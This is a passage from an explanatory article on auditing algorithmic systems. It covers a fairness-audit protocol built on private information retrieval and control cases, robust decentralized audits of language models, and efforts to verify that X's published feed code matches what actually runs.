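3. The auditor chooses a random sample from the pool and fetches the answers through private information retrieval. This technique lets a person look up entries in a database without the owner learning which ones.
4. The auditor compares the approval rates of the two groups.

The auditor sees only the answers in the sample, so the provider reveals no more than in an ordinary audit. The sample includes some control cases for which the auditor already knows the system's real answer, perhaps from using the public service. If the provider has changed any of these answers, the auditor catches it.

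A few false answers can distort an ordinary audit. In a test of 400 people split equally between two groups, two false answers are enough to hide a gap of one percentage point. The researchers calculated what would happen if a provider had to hide half of its gap to pass, with a pool twice the size of the sample and up to 50 control cases for the auditor. The table shows three of their seven comparisons, all with 50 control cases.

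| Data and groups compared | False answers, ordinary audit | False answers, new protocol | Chance of detection, ordinary audit | Chance of detection, new protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| Credit card defaults, gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech on Twitter, language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The improvement depends on how cautious the provider is. In all seven comparisons, the provider gives about as many false answers under the protocol as it would need to remove the gap from the pool entirely. A provider that wants to pass reliably needs that margin, because a random sample may show a larger gap than the pool does. But a provider willing to accept roughly even odds of failing could hide only half of the gap. It would then falsify the same share of answers as in an ordinary audit, and the control cases would expose it no more often. A dishonest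 provider must therefore choose between a serious risk of failing and a greater risk of detection. This is useful, but a smaller improvement than the table suggests.

The check takes little extra work. The provider has to process more cases but doesn't have to change its model. Looking up one answer took about a millisecond in a database of 128 kilobytes and 3.6 seconds in one of 8 gigabytes.

The pool has to resemble the provider's real customers, since a fair result on the pool is little evidence of fairness to anyone else. A few false answers could also hide a gap when one group is small, as in the hate speech data, where the smaller group made up only about 8% of the pool. The protocol also checks decisions rather than the reasons for them. Auditors wouldn't need a shared pool if they could send encrypted cases straight to the committed model, but Godinot and colleagues consider this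 too demanding for most systems at present.

Organisations can also pool results from their own test cases, which may look like ordinary use to the provider. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) study audits shared between bodies such as hospitals and employers. Each organisation puts its confidential cases to a language model and tells the others only how many cases it tried from each group and how many got a positive decision. Adding up these counts gives the same result as one auditor would get with all the cases. Separate estimates can be badly wrong. When 20 simulated auditors had very different sets of cases, many misidentified which group got positive decisions more often.

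The auditors also have to trust each other. In one simulation, two dishonest auditors out of 22 were enough to make an unfair model pass. To counter this, Biswas and colleagues give less weight to auditors whose reports don't fit their own earlier ones. With this defence, clearly unfair models failed the audit even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest, though models close to the limit remained harder to judge. The researchers assume that dishonest auditors don't coordinate, which seems optimistic if they all work for the same provider.

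### Has anyone checked X?

On July 15, 2026, Elon Musk promised that X would invite outside reviewers to "confirm that the open source code is what is running", as quoted by It's FOSS. Later in July, Musk said that the code would be public and open to third-party audits in August. At that point X had not named any auditors or explained how they would work, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home. X published much more code in August, but as of early December no check of the running system appears to have been published, though one may be under way in private.

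Tang wrote in late August that SpaceXAI had invited help with releasing the feed's code. Tang warned that publishing the running model's parameters alone could lead to fraud and wouldn't establish which system X had released. The proposals for hashes, secure hardware and sealed copies are for AI developers in general, and nothing indicates that X has adopted them. A sealed copy would suit X's feed because it could hide the live parameters while they are useful to spammers and still let reviewers examine them later.

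To check that code matches a running program, reviewers normally build the code and compare the resulting program's hash with that of the running one. Outsiders couldn't do this with the May 2026 release. Roberg found in *xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile* that the release lacked build instructions and a file defining more than 60 settings. The August release added many settings, but Roberg's analysis doesn't cover it. Reviewers inside X could use the company's own tools, but the public would then have to trust those reviewers.

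Even a successful check would soon be out of date, because X changes its feed so often. Reviewers would have to come back unannounced, or X would have to publish a hash for every version, including the experimental ones it shows to small groups of users. Musk's promise also concerns the published code, so a successful check would not verify the model parameters and prompts that X still withholds.

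X could also give users a signed receipt for each feed. *x algorithm receipts*, a demonstration by an outside developer, links a ranking to hashes of the code, model, settings and inputs behind it. According to the project's notes, a receipt doesn't prove that anyone used the ranking in production. Receipts would be stronger evidence if X issued them from secure hardware that also ran the live feed.

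Without X's help, outsiders can look for contradictions between the published code and what the running system does. Suppose the published code drops every post from a certain source after 48 hours. If a test account receives a three-day-old post from that source, X must be using different code or settings for that account. If the account never receives one, X may be running the published code or any other code with the same limit.
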